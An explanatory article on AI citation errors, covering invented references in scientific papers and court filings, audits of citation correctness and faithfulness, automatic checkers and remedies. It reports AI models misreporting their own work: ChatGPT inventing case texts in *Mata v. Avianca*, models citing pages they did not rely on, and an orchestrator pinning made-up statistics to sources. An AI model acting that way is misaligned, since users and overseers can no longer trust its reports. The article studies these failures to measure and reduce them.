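Older models often invented references. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated.

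### How a search can pass on an invented work

Retrieval helps because the model can copy a reference from a page instead of composing one, but the page may itself contain an invented reference. Suppose a researcher pastes a reference to a made-up article on bridge corrosion into a real paper. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, lists works it has found only in other papers' references, so the made-up article may get its own entry. When another user asks an assistant for research on bridge corrosion, the assistant finds the paper or the entry and includes the made-up article in its summary.

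The assistant has reported its source accurately, but the user still gets a citation to an article that nobody wrote, and a quick search seems to confirm that the article exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such references, which appear in Google Scholar but match no real publication, have increased steeply since 2024.

### Invented references in scientific papers

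That finding comes from a much larger audit by Zhao and colleagues, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers date from 2020 onward and come from four collections. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed articles, mostly biomedical, and they sampled a random tenth of its recent papers.

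They tested whether the cited works existed in four steps:

1. Software extracted the title from each reference and looked for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed entries that didn't look like academic works and corrected badly extracted titles. After another search of the index, 1.54% of the references remained unmatched.
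3. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a work if they found a clear match or consistent evidence that several papers had cited the same title.
4. They compared the share of unmatched references with its level before ChatGPT and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

The last step matters most, because catalogues have gaps and people garbled titles long before language models existed. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply in all four collections. The table gives the estimated excess for August 2025.

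| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | About one in | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 256 | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 476 | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 52 | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 370 | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. This figure is inexact because nearly two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers examined only a sample.

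Few papers contain many such references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to a tenth) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical author responsible therefore seems to have accepted a few suggestions from a model without checking them, rather than generated a whole paper. Unmatched references were more common in papers by small teams and by researchers with few earlier publications.

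Hallucinated references were markedly more common in computer science and the social sciences than in other fields. Among arXiv's subfields, those whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also tended to have more hallucinated references, with a correlation of 0.44. AI-assisted writing, at least as the researchers measured it, therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between subfields.

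The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect the arrival of AI search and of research assistants that collect citations automatically. If so, access to the web didn't solve the problem and may have spread it. But the only evidence for this is the timing, as the study doesn't record which tools the citing researchers used.

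Moderation and peer review removed few of the invented references. ArXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, though the manuscripts they reject have a higher rate of invented references, which reached 2.2% by August 2025. The researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations got past moderation. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which kept 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Some of those may be real works with garbled titles, because the method estimates how many references are invented without identifying which ones.

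The researchers consider their totals a lower bound. They tested only titles, so a real title with the wrong authors can pass, and an invented work that several papers cite may count as real. The method also covers some fields poorly, including those where reference lists leave out titles. But the excess includes anything else that changed after 2022. For example, a reference to a real article may count as hallucinated if an AI writing tool rewords the article's title beyond recognition. The data end in August 2025, so they can't show whether newer models have reduced the rate.

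A smaller audit also found that reviewers overlook invented references. According to Fortune, GPTZero analysed more than 4,000 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found hallucinated citations in at least 53, or about 1.3%. Three or more reviewers had read each submission. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, GPTZero identified individual references, which other people can look up, but it has a commercial interest in finding hallucinated ones.

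### Invented cases in court

Invented references have caused the most public embarrassment in court, where opposing lawyers have good reason to look them up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Asking a model for the text of a work it has cited therefore does not establish that the work exists, because the model can make up the text too.

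Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such cases since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put his count at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations but sometimes other AI-generated arguments. The entry for *Mata*, for instance, lists ten fabricated items, seven misrepresented cases and one false quotation. Charlotin includes some decisions with alleged but unconfirmed AI use, and he leaves out fake citations that have no apparent connection with AI. His coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

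The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. The latest figure may rise if some decisions reach him late. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases "all things considered". The count alone can't confirm or refute this view, because calculating an error rate also requires the number of filings that lawyers and litigants prepared with AI.

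Nadia Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that most of Charlotin's cases involve people who represent themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee found the same pattern in a separate British collection, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), he provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people who represent themselves and 18% as involving lawyers and law firms. These shares don't show that lawyers are more careful, because nobody knows how many people in each group used AI.

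Public prosecutors in England and Wales have made the same mistake. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes a judgment on the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS)'s decision to continue a case against a child. In her written record of that decision, a senior prosecutor referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, that does not exist. She told the court that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House of Lords decision.

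The judges called her explanation unsatisfactory but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. They said the question was whether any of the principles she had drawn from *R v J* was wrong in law. The child's own barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. The court therefore found no fault with the principles, although the case cited for them was invented.

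### Was it AI?

The judgment doesn't explain how the name *R v J* got into the record, so it may not be an AI hallucination. A person can misremember a case name, copy it wrongly or merge two cases without using AI. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that, in an extradition appeal a few months earlier, the Crown Prosecution Service told the court that generative AI "may have been" the immediate source of some false citations. The CPS said the operative cause was human error, because nobody had verified them.

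A list of AI incidents can leave out uncertainty about whether AI was involved, as a Nebraska case shows. On 4 December 2026, the state's Supreme Court found two fictitious cases cited in the brief for a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but she denied having used generative AI to write that part. The court removed the citations and referred her to its disciplinary counsel without deciding how they had arisen. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a public tracker of AI incidents nevertheless listed the case and gave "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. Her denial doesn't prove that AI played no part, but Lee warns readers of his own tracker that an entry doesn't establish that anyone used AI.

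For this reason, the evidence is better for large numbers of references than for most single ones. Zhao and colleagues can't tell whether a model invented any particular reference. But their baseline already includes garbled titles and slips of memory, and it is hard to see why those errors would have become so much more common in all four collections just as language models came into use.

The evidence on consulting firms' reports is just as uneven, and it is clearest for Deloitte. Its 237-page report for the Australian government in July 2025 cited academic papers that don't exist and contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that Deloitte admitted in a revised version that it had used generative AI. GPTZero found that more than half of the titles in the source table of an EY Canada report match no real source.

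KPMG's report on customer experience and AI agents, which GPTZero criticised in June 2026, is a less clear case of citing works that do not exist. GPTZero judged that five of its 45 citations accurately identify a real source, 28 reword the title or falsify other details of a real source, and 12 are too vague or flawed to tell whether a source exists. These counts don't show that KPMG cited any wholly invented work, although The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that some citations had no matching original. The more serious problem was the report's claims about how UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations use AI, which those organisations disputed. KPMG has removed the report from several of its websites. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed how much AI was involved, if any,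 or which system.

### What checking a catalogue can and can't do

A search in a good catalogue catches a wholly invented work in seconds. In the *Mata* case, searching a court database for any of the six invented decisions would have found nothing. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, builds free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records. In its 2025 judgment in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, the High Court in London listed authoritative legal sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments and the official Law Reports. It said that lawyers have the same duty to check AI research as they do to check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search.

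These legal databases contain the judgments themselves, whereas an entry in Google Scholar may only show that somebody cited a title. Such an entry doesn't rule out that a model made the title up, so finding and opening the work is a much better test.

Catalogue checks also flag some real works, because catalogues are incomplete, particularly for local reports, older books and articles in less common languages. When invented references are rare, most of the flagged works can be real. Suppose a publisher checks 100,000 references, including 390 invented ones, which is arXiv's rate for August 2025. If the catalogue lacks 1% of the real works, the check flags all 390 inventions and 996 real works, so only 28% of the flagged references are invented. Someone has to look at each flagged reference before accusing an author.

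Partly false references are harder to handle. A check that requires the authors, year and title to match will flag many honest mistakes, such as a misspelt name, while a more lenient one will accept a real title with an invented co-author. KPMG's 28 distorted citations could pass or fail depending on how the software compares titles.

Even a perfect catalogue can confirm only that a work exists. A search for *R v J* would have exposed the error in the prosecutor's record. *R v JTB*, the case she named instead, is a real decision, but the child's barrister argued that it doesn't contain the legal propositions in the record.

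## Real sources that do not support the answer

A citation to a real source can still be incorrect or unfaithful. Suppose a model answers that one of Ilse Brandvoort's bridges opened in 1964 and cites a page of local history. The citation is incorrect if the page doesn't support that statement, and unfaithful if the model didn't rely on the page for its answer.

| | The model relied on the page | The model did not rely on the page |
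|---|---|---|
| **The page supports "1964"** | The page gives 1964 as the opening year, and the model took it from there | The page gives 1964, but the model recalled the year from training and then attached the page |
| **The page does not support "1964"** | Building began in 1964 and the bridge opened in 1966, according to the page, and the model confused the two dates | The model recalled 1964 and attached a page that mentions the bridge but gives no dates |

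In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguished correctness from faithfulness because earlier researchers had often used "faithfulness" for both. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents. Their formal definition of a faithful citation is stricter than the table's because it also requires the citation to be correct. They use "post-rationalisation" for cases in the top right cell where the model produces the answer from memory and then finds a document that fits.

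Post-rationalisation affects later answers, even though it makes no difference to this date. A model that bases its answers on its sources has a fair chance of dating even an obscure bridge correctly if it finds a good page. A model that recalls a year and then looks for a matching page will do well on famous bridges and guess on obscure ones, and it will cite a page in both cases. A correct citation looks the same from either model, so readers can't tell from it how the model will produce its next answer. Also, if the county corrects its page to 1965, only the model that bases its answer on the page will change it.

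### Measuring correctness

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined two measures of correctness that many later audits have adopted:

- Citation recall is the share of statements about the world that their citations fully support.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow.

An answer needs both high citation precision and high citation recall. If it makes ten statements and has a single citation, which supports one of them, its precision is 100% but its recall is 10%. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each sentence would have high recall and very low precision.

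The table applies the measures to an invented answer with four statements and five citations.

| Statement and its citations | What the cited pages contain | Statement supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1964 and has three spans (pages A and B) | A gives the year, B the number of spans | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It replaced a ferry (page C) | C describes the ferry and its replacement | Yes | 1 of 1 |
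| It was the country's first bridge of its type (pages B and D) | B calls it "one of the first"; D doesn't mention it | No | 0 of 2 |
| It carries 9,000 vehicles a day (no citation) | | No | |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Pages A and B each support only half of the first statement, but Liu and colleagues count both because together they cover all of it. Page B also partly supports the third statement, but it doesn't count there because the two pages together still don't show that the bridge was the first.

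The traffic figure lowers recall even if it is true. Both measures depend on whether a reader could verify the answer from its citations, so a perfectly cited answer can still repeat its sources' mistakes.

### From the first audit to the newest

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search assistants, and 34 human annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. One answer stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first direct image of a planet outside the solar system. The NASA page it cited instead described the first time researchers had used the telescope to confirm such a planet.

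The 51.5% average recall depends heavily on one product, YouChat, which scored 11.1%. The other three, Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity, averaged 65%. Bing Chat had the highest precision, 89.5%, but annotators found its answers the least useful, apparently because it often copied sentences from its sources whether or not they answered the question. When asked what drives the evolution of society, it copied passages about biological evolution and cited them correctly, but the answer was not much help.

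These products ran on models that are several generations old. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 more recent models as research assistants, which search the web repeatedly and write a cited report. For each citation, the researchers checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.7%, 95.7% and 76.8% on the three checks, and GPT-5.4 scored 100%, 93.7% and 47.7%. Across the eleven commercial models, scores for factual support ranged from 39% to 77%. A reader who skims the linked page will therefore usually find that it loads and is on the right subject, even when it doesn't contain the fact.

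The absolute figures may be too low because the scoring was harsh. A language model judged the pages and gave no credit when it was uncertain. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model that wrote the answer may not have meant it to cover. But the gap between relevance and support is too large for harsh scoring to explain easily.

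More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the claims they were attached to fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. A model with more material may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

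Other audits have found quite different levels of citation support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which 78% of the citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims, and another, DRACO, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) mentions an audit that found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. The audits differ in their questions, in how they divide answers into claims and in how much support they require, so there is no single error rate for AI citations.

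Most audits use questions that researchers chose. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and compared them with answers obtained directly from the companies' models. The donated records include the pages that each search returned, so the researchers could look for support beyond the citations. The citation directly after a claim typically supported it in 30% to 46% of cases. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the remaining claims. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, a further 14% to 53% had support only from a page that the model had retrieved but not cited. Around 15% to 20% or more had no support in any of these pages.

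A misplaced or missing citation does less harm than an invented fact. When a language model rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5, claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, claims supported only by uncited pages averaged 3.33, and unsupported claims averaged 2.84. The number of citations a model gives is a much poorer guide to accuracy than whether its claims are supported, at least in news answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that models that cited more often were not reliably more accurate.

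A claim can also lose its support inside a research assistant, which often divides the work among several models. Some read pages, others write notes on them, and an "orchestrator" writes the report from the notes. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They traced errors through three open systems, whose final reports had citation recalls of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In the best of these, Nvidia's AI-Q, only 3.8% of the extracts copied from single pages were misleading without their context, but 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes had a mistake. Some contained claims that the material didn't support, and others had missing or incomplete citations.

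About 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of those were unsupported claims, and the rest were citation mistakes. In the worst system, TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often attached a precise, made-up statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

### HalluHard

Long conversations give models more opportunities for such errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, built a test around them, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. It works as follows:

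1. The model answers an opening question, such as whether a court would admit a particular witness's testimony. The question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text.
2. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far and with the same instruction.
3. Software extracts individual claims and their references from the answers, and the researchers sample up to five claims per answer.
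4. A judging program searches for each source, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. It then decides whether the reference is right and whether the source supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check. In the researchers' example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper. But according to that paper, each question must have an answer that doesn't change over time.

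Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the judge checks them for software packages and functions that don't exist. One such error counts against the whole answer. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 was run in its "thinking" mode.

| Subject | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
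|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search mostly fixes wrong or non-existent references. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with such references from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. It was less effective at ensuring that sources supported the claims. The share of unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues think the models differed because they chose different sources. GPT-5.2 more often found research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from a link, while Opus relied more on encyclopedias. If so, GPT-5.2 was citing better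 sources that it couldn't read in full.

Search doesn't always improve answers. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and Opus did slightly worse on programming with it. Amani and colleagues compared answers to the same questions with search on and off. Search raised GPT-5.3-chat's factual accuracy from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 3.41 to 3.29. Each model's figures cover only the questions where it had chosen to search.

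In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates generally rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later, because the model's input for each new question includes its earlier answers. In programming, the rates fell, probably because the requests became narrower.

The 30% for Opus counts true claims with the wrong source as failures, so it isn't the share of claims that were false. This rule is stricter than the usual definition of hallucination. The questions are also hard by design, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judge is imperfect too. On about 120 claims, all from research questions, it agreed with the human annotators about content 87.9% of the time, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

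Courts have also received filings that misstated what real sources say. Along with *Ayinde*, the High Court in London considered a damages claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant had researched the law with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on the results without checking them. Of the 45 authorities they cited, 18 did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the words quoted from them or support the points they were cited for.

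### Testing whether the model used its source

Researchers can audit correctness by comparing a statement with the cited document, but to test faithfulness they have to change the documents and see how the citations change. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a model Cohere trained specifically to give cited answers.

1. They gave the model real search queries, each with five retrieved Wikipedia passages, and recorded which words in its answers had citations. For a question about the biggest penguin in the world, these might be "Emperor penguin".
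2. They added those words, without any context, to the end of another passage.
3. They asked the same question again with the altered passage among the documents.
4. They counted how often the model now cited the altered passage for the same words.

A passage that ends with a stray "Emperor penguin" is not evidence that the emperor penguin is the biggest penguin. If the model cites the passage for that claim, it has probably matched words instead of looking for support.

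| Passage that received the extra words | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited before | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The 57% is a share of one kind of planted passage, not of the model's ordinary citations, although the paper's abstract reports a lack of faithfulness in "up to 57% of the citations" and people often repeat it in that form. It also seems to cover only the runs in which the model repeated its original statement, about two-thirds of the total. The 12% for random passages, for example, is 116 out of 936, although the researchers had prepared 1,344. Ordinary search results don't contain planted phrases, so the share of unfaithful citations in normal use could be much lower, or higher.

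The experiment doesn't show where the answer came from either. The model may have read "Emperor penguin" in a good passage and then carelessly cited a second one, without relying on memory. And if a passage about the sizes of penguins ends with "Emperor penguin", a person might also take this for a badly formatted answer. The results do show that matching words in a passage on a matching topic were often enough for this model to cite it. The model cited random passages far less often, so it wasn't matching words alone.

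Some systems make no attempt at faithfulness, because they write the whole answer first and then search for pages that support it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found this design in 18% of the studies that used external sources. The citations may well be correct, but they cannot show how the model produced the answer.

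### How a model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for what determines whether it cites a source. They ran each question, such as the one about Uganda's capital, once with a document that answered it and once with a similar sentence about something else. In both runs, they compared the model's scores for following the answer with the opening bracket of a citation or with a full stop.

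They then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time, and measured how far this moved the decision. The method is called activation patching, and its score is:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the bracket's score minus the full stop's score. "Clean" means the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" means the run with the irrelevant one, and "patched" means the corrupted run after the copying. If the clean, corrupted and patched differences were 4, −2 and 1, the result would be (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or 0.5, so this one location would account for half of the change.

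One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but copying the activations at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. Those activations apparently encoded that the name also occurred in the document. Components in the middle layers then added to this signal. Disrupting a single one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but none could restore much of it alone.

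The activations at "Kampala" were not among the most decisive. We would expect them to matter most if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a separate process may determine whether the model cites a document, based largely on whether the same names appear in the question and the document.

This is a plausible mechanism for the behaviour that Wallat and colleagues observed, but name-matching may work less well outside the experiment. The irrelevant documents were about different subjects, so a shared name was enough to identify the relevant one. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced the answer, which they would need to do to show that the two processes are separate. They studied only one small model, mostly with one document at a time.

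They could also control citing directly. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed. Weakening the components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%, so the model cited more but was still poor at choosing sources.

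### Automatic checkers

Human annotators needed about ten hours to check the 120 claims for HalluHard, so most large audits rely on software. The simplest checkers count the words that a claim and its source share. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context. Entailment models estimate whether one text follows from another, and MiniCheck is built specifically to check claims against documents.

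Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested whether a checker that works on one dataset also works on others. They compared eight checkers with human judgements of whether the cited evidence supported a sentence. The table gives the AUROC of four of the checkers on four datasets, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Checker | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
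|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight checkers on short claims but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore came first. It was also the best on HAGRID, which has long answers too but shorter pieces of evidence, so answer length alone doesn't explain the LFQA result. MiniCheck was never more than 0.06 behind the best checker on any of the four datasets, which makes it the safest choice in the table. On ExpertQA, none of the eight did much better than chance.

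The checker with the best average score on existing datasets may not be the best one for new material. Ding and colleagues simulated this situation by choosing a checker on three datasets and testing it on the fourth. On average, the chosen checker scored 0.172 below the best one available. Developers should instead have people label a sample of the actual material and choose the checker that scores best on it.

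Claude Opus 4.8, prompted to act as a judge, was steadier, with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.92 on the four datasets, but it cost about a hundred times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items. In a separate test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 items. On a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people, so two models that agree about a citation may both be wrong.

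The recent audits by Onweller, Amani, Fan, Hirsch and their colleagues all depend on language models as judges, so this uncertainty affects their results too. These judges may also be too lenient. In *InsightRAG* (2026), an automatic judge and human reviewers agreed on 20 of 24 citations, and the judge was more lenient on the other four. The sample is tiny, but if automatic judges are generally more lenient than humans, audits would miss some unsupported claims.

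### What the remedies achieve

A model can first copy the relevant passage from a source and then write its answer from the copy. Software can easily check that the quoted words appear in the document, and a reader can find them quickly. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. If an inspection report reads "The bridge would have passed at 40 tonnes but for the damaged span", a model could quote the words "passed at 40 tonnes" exactly, even though the bridge did not pass.

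On 50 research tasks, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts copied from the cited pages in place of the other models' notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, with no clear change in the quality of the reports. In a separate trial, they kept the notes and added one sentence telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations. This gave almost the same recall, 69.6%, and a precision of 91.0%. The standard errors on recall are about four points, so the gain of five could partly be chance. With either change, about 30% of the statements that needed support still lacked it.

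**Training with citation rewards.** Developers can also reward a model during post-training for citations that support its claims. Schreieder and colleagues found that 45% of the papers they surveyed trained or retrained a model, but mostly on examples and seldom with rewards. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that did use rewards, DeepMind's GopherCite. GopherCite backed each answer with a quotation from a web page, and human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and the quotation supported it. Its answers met both standards for 80% of a set of factual search queries and 67% of a set of questions that called for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%. GopherCite also generated several candidate answers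 and picked the highest-scoring one, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the training.

Such rewards are only as accurate as the judgements behind them. If a developer used the entailment model from Ding and colleagues' audit to reward long answers like those in LFQA, the rewards would be close to random. Rewarding correct citations also doesn't train a model to be faithful to its sources, because a citation it added after writing its answer gets the same reward as one it relied on. A developer could reward faithfulness by altering a document during training and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

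A second model can check each cited claim and delete those it rejects, but some unsupported claims may still get through. Suppose an assistant writes 100 cited claims, 30 of them unsupported, roughly the rate for Opus 4.5 with search in HalluHard, and the checker agrees with human judges 88% of the time. If it is equally likely to misjudge supported and unsupported claims, it lets through about 4 unsupported claims and wrongly deletes about 8 supported ones. About 6% of the 65 or so that remain are unsupported. If it errs only by accepting unsupported claims, as in the small *InsightRAG* sample, 12 get through and make up about 15% of the 82 that remain.

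Either result would be a large improvement, and checking claims is probably the most effective of the three remedies for correctness if the checker works as well on this material as it did in testing. The assistant could also search again for sources that support the rejected claims instead of deleting them. But a checker that compares claims with their sources can't detect whether the model used those sources, and it will approve a false claim that the model copied accurately from its source.

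## Sources that are quoted correctly but are old or false

An answer can be wrong even if it cites a real document that supports it and the model relied on that document. The document may be out of date, or it may have been false from the start.

Suppose someone asks an assistant on 29 September 2026 who the British prime minister is. The assistant answers "Keir Starmer" and cites a newspaper report of Starmer's speech to the Labour Party conference a year earlier. The report is accurate and calls Starmer prime minister, but Andy Burnham now holds the office. That same day, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Andy Burnham's first Labour Party conference speech as PM* (2026), which examines claims from the speech.

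### Four dates

Four dates determine how recent an answer can be. In this table, the dates for the model and the search engine are made up, but the date of the question is real.

| Date | What it limits | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | What the model can answer from memory | June 2025 |
| Date of the source | What its writer could have known | 30 September 2025 |
| Date of indexing | Which version of a page the search engine can find | 1 October 2025 |
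| Date of the question | The moment at which the answer has to be true | 29 September 2026 |

A search engine searches an index, a stored record of pages that its programs update by revisiting them, rather than reading the whole web for each question. A page's date of indexing is the date of the last visit. If a government page changes after that date, the engine still matches queries against the old text.

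How much an old source matters depends on how often the fact changes. If a fact changes at random, on average once in every period L, the probability that evidence of age a is out of date is:

P(out of date) = 1 − e^(−a/L)

If an office changes hands about every four years, a year-old page naming its holder has a 22% chance of being out of date. If officials revise a death toll about once a week, a page reporting it has a 63% chance of being out of date after one week and a 98% chance after four. Claude Shannon's birthday never changes, so the age of a page giving it doesn't matter. The formula is a rough guide because elections and resignations don't happen at random.

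### Five routes to the wrong prime minister

The assistant could arrive at "Keir Starmer" in several ways:

1. It doesn't search, and it names the prime minister it remembers from its training text, which ends in June 2025.
2. It searches, but the index is stale. The government's page now names Burnham, while the search engine still has last year's copy.
3. The index is current, but an older page ranks higher. Pages about Starmer have had longer to collect links from other sites, which search engines treat as a sign of importance. The model may also make this worse by writing a query such as "Keir Starmer prime minister", which mostly finds pages that confirm what it remembers.
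4. It retrieves a page that names Burnham but gives the answer it remembers from training.
5. It relies on a page that somebody has since corrected. For example, an editor accidentally restores an old version of an encyclopedia article and repairs it an hour later, but another site copies the article in between, and the model reads the copy.

In every case, the assistant can attach the 2025 newspaper report, and a reader who opens it will find Starmer described as prime minister.

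### Training text can be older than the cutoff

A model that answers from memory may be more out of date than its stated training cutoff suggests. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's reported cutoff from its effective cutoff for a particular resource, such as Wikipedia. The effective cutoff is the date of the version the model matches most closely.

To find it, they collected 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, using a quantity called perplexity:

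perplexity = e^(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave token i. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Better predictions give a lower perplexity. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

| Model | Wikipedia text in its training data | Version it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J | A copy from March 2020 | March 2020 |
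| RedPajama | A copy from March 2023, plus older web pages | 2019 |
| FalconRW | No pages from Wikipedia itself, only copies on other sites | About January 2020 |

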